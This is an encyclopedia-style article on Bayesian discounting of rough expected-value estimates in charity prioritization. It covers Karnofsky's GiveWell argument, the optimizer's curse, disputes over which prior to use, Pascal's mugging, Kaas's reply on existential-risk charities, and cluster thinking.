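# Bayesian discounting of speculative expected-value estimates in longtermist and AI-risk cause prioritization

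## The 2011 argument for discounting rough estimates

Bayesian discounting moves an estimate toward what one would have expected before seeing it, and moves it further the rougher the estimate is. The practice became a subject of debate in philanthropy in August 2011, when the charity evaluator GiveWell published *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. He argued that donors who trust rough calculations of the good their money does are often making a fundamental mistake. His argument matters most for causes whose estimated benefits are both enormous and hard to check, especially preventing human extinction.

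Suppose a donor is choosing between two ways to give away a million dollars. One is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria, which randomized trials suggest would save 200 lives with the money. The other is a research group that hopes to make human extinction slightly less likely. Nobody can measure the group's effect, but extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later. If a trillion people would otherwise live in the future, and the grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, then its expected value, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is a thousand lives. That is five times the estimate for the bednets. But the one in a billion is a guess, and if it is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the expected value could be as low as one life or as high as a million.

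Karnofsky used the name "explicit expected-value" reasoning for ranking options by a calculated estimate taken at face value, however rough the estimate is. One of his examples came from Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can, a group that recommended charities based on cost-effectiveness. Crouch had argued in 2010 that a deworming charity was worth recommending even if the quarter of its budget spent on other work achieved nothing, because the cost of saving a year of healthy life would rise only from $3.40 to $4.60. Karnofsky objected that Crouch took the $3.40 as known. Karnofsky also reported meeting numerous people who thought that charities working against sudden extinction must be the best ones, since "any imaginable probability of success" would put them ahead.

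Several of Karnofsky's objections do not depend on mathematics. A man who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should not walk past because of a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Donors who reward high estimates without asking how well grounded they are give charities a reason to hide the details of their work. Such donors also have little reason to fund a sceptical inquiry into whatever currently tops their list, where it would be most useful. Karnofsky said he had more confidence in these intuitions than in the formal argument, and would probably keep his view if the formal argument failed.

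### Priors and shrinkage

The formal argument starts from restaurant reviews. One restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and another has 200 averaging 4.75. The second is plainly the safer bet, yet a ranking by averages puts the first on top. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers by its users' reviews, dealt with the same problem by giving each beer, in effect, ten extra reviews at the average for the whole site, which was then 3.66:

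adjusted rating = (v × R + 10 × 3.66) / (v + 10)

Here v is the number of reviews and R is their average. A beer with three five-star reviews scores about 3.97, and one with a hundred scores about 4.88. The formula gives the established restaurant 4.70 and the other 3.97.

The ten imaginary reviews serve as a prior, the probability distribution one holds for a quantity before seeing a particular estimate of it. Estimate error is the random gap between what three reviewers report and how good the beer really is, and statisticians usually describe its size by a standard deviation. Shrinkage, or Bayesian adjustment, means moving a noisy estimate toward the average of the prior, and further the noisier it is.

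BeerAdvocate gave no reason for using ten imaginary reviews, and Karnofsky could not think what a reason would look like. With a hundred instead, the beer with a hundred five-star ratings would score only 4.33. Beer ratings at least have an obvious average to shrink toward. For a deworming charity, one might use the average for deworming charities, health charities or altruistic spending of any kind, and nobody has the figure for any of them. Karnofsky admitted all this but did not think it justified leaving out the prior.

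### The optimizer's curse

Even an unbiased analyst needs to apply shrinkage when using estimates to choose the best option. Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85 because the option with the most favorable error ranks first. With ten options, the highest averages 1.54. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this tendency for the option with the highest estimate to fall short of it.

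*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The best option's overestimate averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The average disappointment therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever errors can change the choice.

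The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. When three options are truly worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment falls to 0.54, and with values of −3, 0 and 3 it falls to 0.07. (These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction; they had originally printed 0.22 for the first case because of a faulty simulation.) The curse is also weaker when the options share the same errors. If every estimate on a list rests on the same guess about the number of future people, a mistake in that guess raises or lowers them all together and doesn't favor any one of them.

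The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse is over-optimism about the chosen option and need not mean the choice was bad. If all the estimates are equally rough and the options share one prior, shrinkage lowers every figure but leaves the order unchanged. A donor would expect less from the top charity but still give to it. Karnofsky's argument requires some estimates to be much rougher than others, so that the correction can change the order.

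### The normal model

For that he turned to Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who worked out the mathematics at GiveWell's request. Let the true value V have a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation s, and let the estimate X be V plus a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation e. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a given V in light of X is proportional to the prior probability of V multiplied by the probability of an error of size X − V:

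exp(−(V − m)² / 2s²) × exp(−(X − V)² / 2e²)

The exponents add up to a quadratic in V, so the product is another normal curve. Completing the square puts its centre at

adjusted value = (m/s² + X/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

This is the average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The beer formula has the same structure, with numbers of reviews as the weights. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expression reduces to X / (1 + e²). An estimate of 10 then becomes 8 if its error is 0.5, 5 if its error is 1, and about 0.1 if its error is 10, which puts zero one standard deviation from the estimate.

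The pseudonymous blogger titotal combines this with the optimizer's curse in a simulation in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026). The simulation has 30 charitable projects whose true effects come from one distribution, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives. Half are "grounded", with an estimate error of 50 lives, and half are "speculative", with an error of 200. A donor who takes the highest estimate picks a speculative project 93% of the time, and most of those picks are wrong. A donor who ignores the speculative projects saves nearly twice as many lives. The Bayesian correction multiplies grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2. With it, the donor picks a grounded project nine times in ten, chooses correctly about 75% of the time, and does better than under any of the simpler rules.

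This demonstrates Karnofsky's point clearly, but it assumes, as titotal acknowledges, that both groups of projects have the same spread of true effects. The weight depends on the ratio of the error to that spread, so if speculative projects were four times as uncertain and their true effects also four times as varied, they would get the same weight as the others. A believer in extinction prevention will answer that the true effects of such projects do vary more, because most attempts do nothing and a few matter enormously. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) ran a similar calculation on extinction itself, simulating the ranking of a hundred threats to humanity. The median overestimate of the top threat was a factor of more than 50,000, though titotal warns that this number could itself be off by orders of magnitude.

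### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky also applied the normal model to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, posed in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. The threat is almost certainly empty, but a few symbols are enough to write a number of deaths so large that multiplying it by any sensible probability still gives a gigantic result. The term covers any case in which a baseless promise or threat of enormous size seems to dominate an expected-value calculation.

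Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the thought experiment as a dialogue with numbers that are easy to follow. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day of life to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers, and will use them to keep any promise, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is therefore 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. He had reasoned better earlier, when the mugger offered him 2,000 times the wallet's contents in cash and he replied that repayment of so large a sum was much less likely than repayment of a small one. The mugger succeeds by getting him to assign the same probability to every promise, however extravagant.

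Karnofsky's solution brings the earlier instinct back. Measure value in standard deviations of the prior, and let someone estimate the value of an action at X. If the estimate is so rough that the right answer could easily be 0 or 2X, its error has a standard deviation of about X. Putting e = X into the formula gives

adjusted value = X / (X² + 1)

which for large X is just under 1/X. The adjusted value reaches its peak of one half at X = 1, and beyond that point a larger claim is worth less. A threat to harm one person should then count for more than a threat to harm a hundred, and that should count for more than a threat to harm some astronomical number, which was how Karnofsky thought a sensible person would react. The reason is not mysterious. A measurement with an error of a million can hardly tell a true value of 0 from a true value of 2, so anyone who receives it should go on believing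 roughly what they believed before.

All of this depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error stays fixed, the adjusted value is X divided by a constant, so it rises without limit as X grows. The table compares these two cases with a flat discount, which Karnofsky also objected to.

| Claimed value X | Adjusted, error equal to X | Adjusted, error fixed at 10 | X with a flat 99.99% discount |
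|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 9,901 | 100 |

Assuming that the error grows with the estimate is surely reasonable for a mugger, since he can add zeros at will and brings no more evidence for the larger number than for the smaller. It is also reasonable where an analyst multiplies several guesses together, because a mistake in any factor scales with the product. But the assumption can heavily discount even careful estimates. If the error is only a tenth of the estimate, the same formula gives an adjusted value that peaks at 5, when X is 10, and drops to about 0.1 when X is 1,000, although zero is then ten standard deviations away from the estimate. It is hard to believe that good evidence should count for so little. The normal prior is at least as responsible for that result as the roughness of the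 estimate, since it makes a true value of 1,000 all but impossible from the start.

The last column of the table represents a common reply to doubts about speculative estimates, which is that even if the analysis is 99.99% likely to be wrong, 0.01% of a huge number is still huge. Assuming such a high chance of error seems conservative, but Karnofsky thought it wasn't. The right discount depends on how weak the estimate is, how firm the prior is and how far apart the two are, and a percentage chosen because it sounds modest doesn't reflect any of these. In his model, the flat discount is too harsh for claims below 100 and far too lenient for claims above it. It reduces a claim of a million to 100, while the formula reduces it to a millionth.

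However, someone who sincerely gives the huge value a 0.01% chance holds a different prior, one that gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does. They have not made an arithmetic error. The philosopher Toby Ord, also of Giving What We Can, made a related point in the comments under the GiveWell post. He accepted the Bayesian adjustment but denied that a normal or log-normal distribution was right for the mugger.

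### What Karnofsky claimed

Karnofsky concluded that any method that relies only on rough estimates of expected value, with no preference for the better-grounded ones, is flawed. He also concluded that the adjustment needed to fix it is usually too hard to make by formula, so donors have to rely on judgement. He thought that his own sense of what to expect from a charity drew on far more experience than he could write down, and that a formal prior built only from what he could name and justify would be less accurate. He granted that gut feeling can be an excuse for believing what one likes, but still preferred stating an intuition openly and letting others argue with it to offering a checkable formula that left out most of the information. Amodei likewise meant the mathematics to show that raw estimates mislead, and doubted that anyone could use it to compute better ones.

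Karnofsky also rejected the argument, which he had heard from others, that people can take rough estimates literally because they have no prior. In the formula, a very wide prior leaves an estimate almost unchanged. He replied that everyone has some experience of what their actions tend to achieve. A donor can look for more lines of evidence, as independent of one another as possible. Four independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, have a combined error of 5, which raises the adjusted value from about 0.1 for a single estimate to about 0.38.

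GiveWell later took a similar approach. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes sceptical adjustments to key inputs, such as the size of a treatment's effect, as GiveWell's main guard against the optimizer's curse. For deworming, titotal reports that GiveWell multiplies the income gains found in follow-ups to a single experiment by 0.13. That number reflects a judgement about one body of evidence and does not correct for the way GiveWell selects the highest-scoring options from a long list, and titotal doubts that the practice fully deals with the curse.

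The 2011 post made a narrow claim about extinction. It rejected the argument that any imaginable chance of success is enough. Many readers thought it ruled out the whole cause, but Karnofsky (2014) denied this outright in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*. He wrote that he had long considered reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause, and that his remarks on uncertainty could not by themselves settle where anyone should give. He opposed a particular chain of reasoning, in which someone hears that a donation will save the equivalent of 10^50 lives, feels too unsure to assign a probability below one in a million, and concludes that the donation is worth at least 10^44 lives. This reasoning turns doubt about the claim into near-certainty about the donation's value. He did not want people to push uncertain probabilities toward zero either. He thought a donor who had got to know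 the people and the issues well enough to reduce the uncertainty could rightly support a charity with a very small chance of success.

Karnofsky added that his prior concerned the expected value of actions, not their outcomes. Someone can believe that some investments will make fortunes and still doubt that any stranger's tip is a good investment. Karnofsky could therefore say that he would happily pay a dollar for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, but would refuse to give a dollar to a man on the street who claimed he would save N lives with it. However large N is, the reliable gamble has an expected value of ten lives, and there is good reason to believe that figure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, asked him to note that it considered the risk it works on highly probable, in which case the argument about tiny probabilities would not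 apply.

Ord argued that none of this counts against maximizing expected value. He wrote that if a person scores 150 on one IQ test, one should expect a lower score on the next, and that Giving What We Can already lowered its estimates informally in the same way. In his view, Karnofsky had confused the policy of choosing the option with the highest expected value with the question of how to calculate it, and only bad calculation was at fault. Other readers made the same complaint, and they were right in principle, since Karnofsky never rejected the goal. Karnofsky was less convinced that they agreed with him in practice. Giving What We Can was still telling donors that certain charities were about 100 times more effective than typical health programmes in poor countries, and it had published nothing on how large the error in that figure might be.

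Amodei, in the same comments, thought that Ord's distinction missed the point. He read Karnofsky as saying that expected value may be the right goal, but that writing down probabilities and payoffs is usually a poor way to reach it because the calculations are too hard. Amodei granted that this is a practical objection, but called it "a very general objection" rather than a technicality about one kind of estimate. In principle, one could explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth, but the attempt would teach nobody anything. The expected value of promoting the rule of law in a country is also hard to calculate. It seemed to him that people who do a great deal of good have a sense of which effects are large and which are small, and seldom do explicit calculations.

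Jonah Sinick, another participant, replied that the true values of philanthropic projects may differ by many orders of magnitude, and that people relying on intuition alone often miss such differences. A thousand lives and a million lives can feel much the same, which is a real difficulty for anyone who would leave the matter to judgement. Sinick thought explicit calculation would be most useful for comparing efforts against global catastrophes with one another and with foreign aid, the comparisons GiveWell had done least to make. Amodei disagreed about the catastrophes. He thought most of the extreme threats under discussion were poorly understood and far off, and that the question for a donor in 2011 was whether anyone could yet do anything about them.

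## The dispute over which prior to use

Karnofsky chose a normal prior to keep the mathematics simple, and he used it again in a November 2011 follow-up post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. Carl Shulman, who wrote on existential risk, objected in the comments that nobody who knows the facts about vaccines can hold such a prior. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones. A normal distribution puts only about one charity in 30,000 more than four standard deviations above the median, and one in hundreds of billions more than seven above it. If the average is zero, a charity 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile lies 128 standard deviations above the average. Anyone who held this prior would have to blame the vaccine results on error or fraud, however many trials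 confirmed them.

Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable and proposed a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of the value follows a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), a charity 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile is only 3.3 standard deviations above the median, and about one charity in 1,900 does at least that well. Ord thought even this prior's upper tail was too thin to allow for smallpox eradication or the Green Revolution, and pointed out that a log-normal prior assigns zero probability to charities that do harm.

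Shulman called another of his objections the "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity has a fair chance of a long future with an enormous population, some efforts to prevent extinction must be immensely cost-effective. For a few million dollars a year over two decades, for instance, astronomers found and checked 90% of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. A thin-tailed prior makes immense cost-effectiveness all but impossible, so it implies that humanity has no such future. Nobody should be able to learn that just by thinking about charities. Shulman thought the argument also worked against a log-normal prior, though less strongly. Its strength depends on the prior's width. If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, a project ten billion times as good as the median is ten standard deviations out, with a probability of about one in 10^23. If the standard deviation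 is two orders of magnitude, the same project is five standard deviations out, with a probability of one in 3.5 million.

### The width of a log-normal prior

The same sensitivity appears when a donor adjusts an estimate. Let the median project be worth 1, and let the error have a median of 1, so that an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Write s for the standard deviation of the prior and e for that of the error, both in orders of magnitude, and L for the base-10 logarithm of the estimate. The weight on the estimate is w = s² / (s² + e²), as in the normal model, and

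adjusted value = 10^(wL + 1.15we²)

The second term in the exponent accounts for the uncertainty that remains after the adjustment, which raises the mean of a log-normal distribution above its median because high values raise the mean more than low values reduce it. The table applies the formula to a speculative estimate of 1,000,000 with an error of two orders of magnitude and a solid estimate of 100 with an error of 0.3 orders.

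| Standard deviation of the prior | Speculative project, adjusted | Solid project, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders | 4 | 35 |
| 1 order | 130 | 85 |
| 2 orders | 200,000 | 114 |

From the top row to the bottom, the solid project's value changes by a factor of about three, and the speculative project's by a factor of almost 50,000. A donor who thinks projects vary little should fund the solid one, and a donor who thinks they vary a lot should fund the speculative one. In the middle row, the speculative project has the higher mean, but its median is 16 against the solid project's 68. Karnofsky used medians in 2014 because the means of very heavy-tailed distributions came out unrealistically high. He held that his qualitative points applied to means too, but the middle row shows that the choice between means and medians can decide a ranking.

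With a fixed error, a larger claim always has a larger adjusted value here. If the error grows with the claim, the peak that Karnofsky found in the normal model returns, but it is much flatter. For example, with the prior whose standard deviation is one order of magnitude, an estimate of a thousand with an error of three orders has an adjusted value of 22, and an estimate of a million with an error of six orders has 19. The adjusted value never falls below about 14, the mean of the prior, however large the claim.

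It is unclear how a donor should choose the width of the prior, though the choice can change the results. Karnofsky recalled that when BeerAdvocate weakened its prior, little-known beers overtook the mainstream ones at the top of its list. David Barry, a reader of the 2011 GiveWell post, worked through an example using charities that treat a parasitic disease. He took a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that only 5% of such charities do better than that. If the middle 95% of charities span one order of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, the typical one saves a life for $260. If they span four, it needs $4,500. *On Priors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to infer the shape of the distribution from a published list of cost-effectiveness estimates for health programmes. Errors in those estimates make the programmes look more different than they are, and data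 on health programmes are of little use for judging projects to prevent extinction.

### Heavy tails

The shape of a prior's tails can matter as much as its width. An estimate far above what one expected could come from an unusual project or an unusual error, and under Bayes' rule the less rare of the two is the more probable explanation. If the prior and the error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior is centred on zero, an estimate of 10 is adjusted to 5. Suppose instead that the error is normal but the prior has a heavy tail, with a density that falls only as the 2.5th power of the distance from the centre. A true value near 10 is then rare but possible, while an error of 10 is still next to impossible, so the adjusted value is about 9.75. With a normal prior and a heavy-tailed error, it is about 0.25. It is a general result in Bayesian statistics that people should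 largely believe an extreme estimate if their prior has heavier tails than the error, and largely ignore it if the error has the heavier tails.

The rule does not obviously favour either side. The true effects of philanthropic projects surely have a heavy tail, as smallpox eradication suggests. But the errors in estimates of lives saved per dollar of AI research also have a heavy tail, because each estimate is a product of several guesses, and a single bad assumption can inflate it a millionfold.

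### Kaas's reply

MIRI, the AI-risk charity, paid for *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013), a long reply to Karnofsky. The paper accepts the principle of shrinkage and illustrates it with a charity that hopes to invent a fictional device. The device has a 50% chance of being mildly useful, with a value of 1, and one chance in 10,000 of curing lung cancer, with a value of 100. Otherwise it is worthless. An analyst who is right half the time, and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, reports that the value is 100. This report makes the cure four times as likely relative to the alternatives, yet the modest use still contributes 12.5 times as much expected value as the cure. That result depends on the prior. If the cure had started with one chance in 100, it would contribute eight times as much as the modest use.

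One of Kaas's three complaints about Karnofsky's argument was that it risked counting a prior twice. An analyst who has already lowered a figure because it looked too good has applied a prior, and a donor who shares that prior should not lower the figure again. In the normal example above, where an estimate of 10 becomes 5, a second adjustment would wrongly make it 2.5. Kaas's case did not depend on this complaint, and Karnofsky replied that he had never recommended adjusting twice for the same reason.

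The weightier complaint was that only an extreme prior can turn existential-risk charities from good bets into bad ones. Kaas simplified the problem by supposing that an estimate is either right or worth nothing. Using 2013 figures, he put the cost of saving a life through international aid at about $1,000. For AI research he used roughly ten cents, from a talk in which Anna Salamon estimated that each dollar saves eight people now alive. The ratio is 10,000, so even if future generations count for nothing, aid does more good per dollar only if the AI estimate has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Kaas made a similar calculation for the asteroid search, which he put at about $10,000 per present life, ten times the cost of aid. But each $10,000 also preserved one ten-billionth of humanity's future, so the search would match aid if the whole future mattered ten times as much as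 everyone now alive.

The AI comparison is weaker than it looks. Salamon had multiplied four guesses (80% that AI arrives, 80% that it kills everyone without safeguards, 40% that safeguards succeed, 30% that current work makes the difference) to get about 7%. An all-or-nothing model cannot represent an estimate that is merely a thousand times too high, or research that makes matters worse, as Karnofsky thought MIRI's might. It also has the form of the flat discount that Karnofsky had already rejected, since it uses a single probability that the estimate is right, which does not fall as the claim grows.

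In Kaas's other example, the prior probability does fall as the payoff grows. The number of lives a charity can save with a million dollars follows a Pareto distribution, a power law, with a minimum of 10 and an exponent of 1.5, so the probability of saving at least x lives is (10/x)^1.5. If aid charities claim 1,000 lives and existential-risk charities claim 100,000, the prior probabilities of doing at least that well are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The second probability is 1,000 times lower, but the payoff is 100 times larger, so multiplying probability by lives leaves only a tenfold gap in favor of aid charities.

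That comparison leaves out the evidence, and there is much more of it for aid. Once trials have made a donor nearly sure that aid will save the 1,000 lives, the existential-risk charity needs a 1 in 100 chance of saving its 100,000 to match aid's expected value. Its evidence must multiply the odds by about 10,000. Kaas thought this achievable because a donor need only narrow the million charities down to a hundred, and most are obviously not trying to have effects on this scale. But knowing what a charity is trying to do shows only that it is a candidate, which is weaker evidence than trials showing that bednets save lives.

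Finally, Kaas argued that nothing justifies an extreme prior. Under the normal prior, the density ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10^22 times lower than at the mean. He imagined a magic coin that always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that people can save, and is otherwise fair. Most people would change their minds after a few dozen heads in a row, but overcoming odds of 10^22 to one would take more than seventy.

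### Karnofsky's answers

Karnofsky replied under Kaas's post that his prior was about how actions compare in expected value, not how large an outcome can be, so he had not assigned a tiny probability to any event. Suppose one action has a 1 in 10^10 chance of saving 10^30 lives and another has an even chance of saving one life. The calculated gap in expected value may be wrong because the first action is less likely to work than it seems, or because the second has large effects that nobody counted. Saving one person helps others in turn, and the effects may reach far into the future.

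The philosopher Nick Beckstead used the same idea against the doomsday argument. If ordinary actions also shape the far future, all actions may have enormous value, and a narrow prior over how they compare implies nothing about humanity's prospects. He added that past triumphs do not refute a narrow prior over expected value, just as a share's soaring price does not prove that investors could have known it was underpriced. This point defends the narrow prior against the example of the Green Revolution, but less well against that of vaccines, which donors can fund today having seen the trial results.

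Kaas had tried to estimate such indirect effects and found them small. He supposed that a poor country of 100 million people would bring forward the settlement of space by a month, and used a model in which each year of delay puts about one galaxy in 6.3 billion out of reach. On these assumptions, saving one life is worth about as much as cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10^19. Kaas acknowledged that economic growth might also change the risk of extinction, but left that out of the calculation. Any such change could easily matter more than the delay, so his estimate is weak evidence that the indirect effects are small.

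Karnofsky also appealed to experience, writing under the November post that rough calculations could have predicted enormous value for many past actions, few of which had lived up to it. He was therefore sceptical of claims like a "1% chance of saving the world". Kaas answered that a few failures are weak evidence against a project said to have only a modest chance of success. If ten projects each have a 10% chance, all ten will fail about a third of the time. Karnofsky also believed that philanthropy is efficient enough to make extraordinary bargains suspicious. Kaas thought AI risk could be an exception because experts disagreed about whether the problem existed and work on smaller disasters would not solve it as a by-product, though this described 2013 better than it describes the present.

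Karnofsky's most useful answer was to suggest testing whether the probability of an impact above X falls faster than X rises. He expected his conclusions to hold under any reasonable prior that passes, including most power laws, and thought that any prior that fails would have absurd consequences. He had not proved this, but part of it is easy to see. A power law that passes has a finite mean. In Kaas's Pareto distribution the mean is 30 lives, and a claim with no evidence behind it cannot move a donor's estimate far from that. A Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 0.5 fails the test, and its mean is infinite. If a stranger's claim only sets an upper limit on X, the expected value under this prior is the square root of the number claimed, so an unsupported promise to save a trillion lives has an expected value of a million lives.

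However, a speculative charity can still win under a prior that passes the test. Kaas's prior passes, and under it the evidence required to put existential risk ahead is finite in strength.

### Pascal's mugging without a thin tail

If a prior fails the test, a mugger can always win by promising more. Karnofsky took that as a reason to reject such priors. Kaas objected that a probability has to come from a model of the world, not from a wish for sensible decisions. One well-known way of choosing priors, Solomonoff induction, does fail the test. It halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it, but a very short program can describe a tower of exponents trillions of levels high. Yudkowsky explained in *Pascal's Muggle* that it is easy to construct scenarios whose size grows vastly faster than their complexity, so the stakes rise faster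 than the probability falls.

The economist Robin Hanson argued for a steeper decline. If one person decides the fate of N others, at most about one person in N can be in that position, so the prior chance of being the decider should fall as 1/N. This cancels the N in the stakes, leaving only the evidence to count. In a comment on Kaas's post, Yudkowsky calculated that a claim to affect 10^50 lives would need 166 bits of evidence to overcome the penalty, which is a lot but attainable. The same penalty applies to honest work on extinction, and it makes other explanations of humanity's apparent position more likely, such as that people live in a simulation or that settling space is impossible. The mugger's argument also works again on anyone who gives even a small probability to Hanson's reasoning being wrong. And because the penalty depends on the number of people affected, it is unclear how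 it would stop Bostrom's mugger, who promised all the extra days of life to Pascal.

Another response is to bound utility, so that each additional life adds less value and the total never exceeds some limit. This defeats the mugger completely but creates another problem. One commenter on Kaas's post took the value of n good lives to be 1 − 1/n². Saving ten lives for certain is then worth 0.99, while a 90% chance of saving any number is worth at most 0.9. Someone with these values would save ten people for certain and let everyone else die rather than take a 90% chance of saving everyone. A function that approaches its limit more slowly avoids this case but not every case like it. In 2013 Karnofsky rejected bounded utility because it would stop him paying for a reliable but tiny chance of saving a vast number of lives. By 2014 he thought a bound might be appropriate, but not enough by itself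 to explain why reliability matters.

One could instead ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but whether a risk falls below it depends on how one divides the risk up. A 1 in 100 risk of extinction per century is about 1 in 5 billion per minute. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of crossing a road without looking, with a risk of being hit of perhaps eight in a million each time. The risk from one crossing is easy to dismiss, but a person who did this daily for fifty years would have about a 14% chance of being hit.

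Finally, one can accept the conclusion. This is less absurd than it sounds. A person who cares about enormous payoffs should still rarely pay an actual mugger, because the money is more likely to produce such a payoff elsewhere. But the donor's decisions would then depend on whichever remote possibility has the largest stakes.

### Planning for a mugger

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue and asks how much of the trouble shrinkage can remove. Pascal's friend Arnauld tells him to plan for tomorrow's muggers by allowing for his own mistakes about tiny probabilities. Suppose half the muggers have a 1 in 10^16 chance of being honest, half have a 1 in 10^20 chance, and Pascal cannot tell which is which. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and offers a payoff whose expected value, on that estimate, is 1.5 wallets. If Pascal guesses the higher probability,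 his estimate is 10,000 times too high half the time, and the offer is worth only about 0.75 wallets on average. If he guesses the lower, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is worth about 7,500 wallets on average. Pascal should therefore plan to pay only the muggers who strike him as less honest.

A more realistic model has the same odd feature. In this model, Pascal's errors are symmetric in orders of magnitude, so his estimates are too high on average. For example, the mean of 10^-16, 10^-15 and 10^-14 is nearly four times the middle value. The prior centres on 10^-16 with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and the error has a standard deviation of three. Russell has Arnauld conclude that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225, which appears to be a mistake. With those standard deviations, the median of the adjusted probability is about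 1/590 of the estimate, but the mean, which determines expected value, is 2.6 times the estimate. A discount of about 225 would be correct if Pascal's estimate were near 10^-8.

The dialogue's main conclusion does not depend on that number. Any such discount is finite, so a mugger who can name any sum can name one large enough to outweigh it, and shrinkage does not solve the theoretical puzzle. But nobody raises the stakes in response to philanthropists' estimates, so a finite correction may be enough to change their decisions, provided they know what kinds of mistakes they tend to make.

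### Whether anyone has a prior

In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a former GiveWell analyst doubted that donors could know which prior to use. The writer David Chapman had used "wrong-way reduction" for a supposed solution that is harder to carry out than the problem it is meant to solve. The analyst argued that Bayesian adjustment works well for an organisation with long records of both its forecasts and its results. Donors choosing between causes have no such records, so they have to invent a prior, and "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution." The analyst tried to estimate the probability that whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, would be developed within a lifetime. The analyst's estimate moved from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the analyst then settled on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

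The essay also questions whether Karnofsky's method is Bayesian at all. Anyone who can draw a prior can do the calculation, even if they cannot justify the curve. Since Karnofsky held that people can rarely do the calculation reasonably, perhaps his intuitions were ordinary critical thinking described in mathematical terms, rather than a prior. Karnofsky could reply that people often judge consistently without being able to write down how, but then nobody else can check the width of his prior. In the log-normal example, widening the prior from half an order of magnitude to two raises the estimate for the speculative project from 4 to 200,000. The same objection applies to those who multiply a guessed probability of preventing extinction by the size of the future.

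Nate Soares of MIRI, whom the essay quotes, held that a person who has to act must eventually turn all uncertainty into probabilities. Economists have developed alternatives. Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that someone unsure which prior is right should consider several and choose the action that does best under the most pessimistic one. In *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*, Freitas-Groff (2020) doubts that this rule would lead a donor away from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate such choices. He thinks the donor would more likely still work on the far future but concentrate on preventing suffering there.

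## Limiting the weight of uncertain models: sequence and cluster thinking

Bayesian adjustment requires a prior, and for a speculative project the width of that prior can determine the answer. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (June 2014), Karnofsky defended cluster thinking, which does not require an explicit prior. Sequence thinking means deciding by a single model that chains best guesses together, and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking means weighing several models and limiting how much an uncertain one can count.

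Karnofsky's example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus, a cause of fatal diarrhoea, and a charity whose basic research might help people settle space one day. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar and then discounts the estimates. They cut the vaccine estimate by 50% because costs may be higher and the evidence weaker than they look, and then by another 50% for doubts about the organisation. They cut the space estimate by 95% because the calculation is so speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccine charity, and 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. Multiplied together, these discounts leave a quarter of the vaccine estimate and one part in 8,000 of the space estimate. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than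 2,000 times as high, as it is in Karnofsky's example. An estimate that counts everyone who might live on other planets can easily be that high.

A cluster thinker considers the same facts and chooses the vaccines. The vaccine charity's estimated value is very high and unlikely to be badly wrong. The space charity's estimated value is higher still, even after the discounts, but it counts for little because it is so uncertain. The donor is also fairly confident that the quality of the organisation, expert opinion and the track record each favour vaccines. The donor does not have to decide how likely space settlement is or what it would be worth, and raising the uncertain estimate would not change the decision. Karnofsky would give a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

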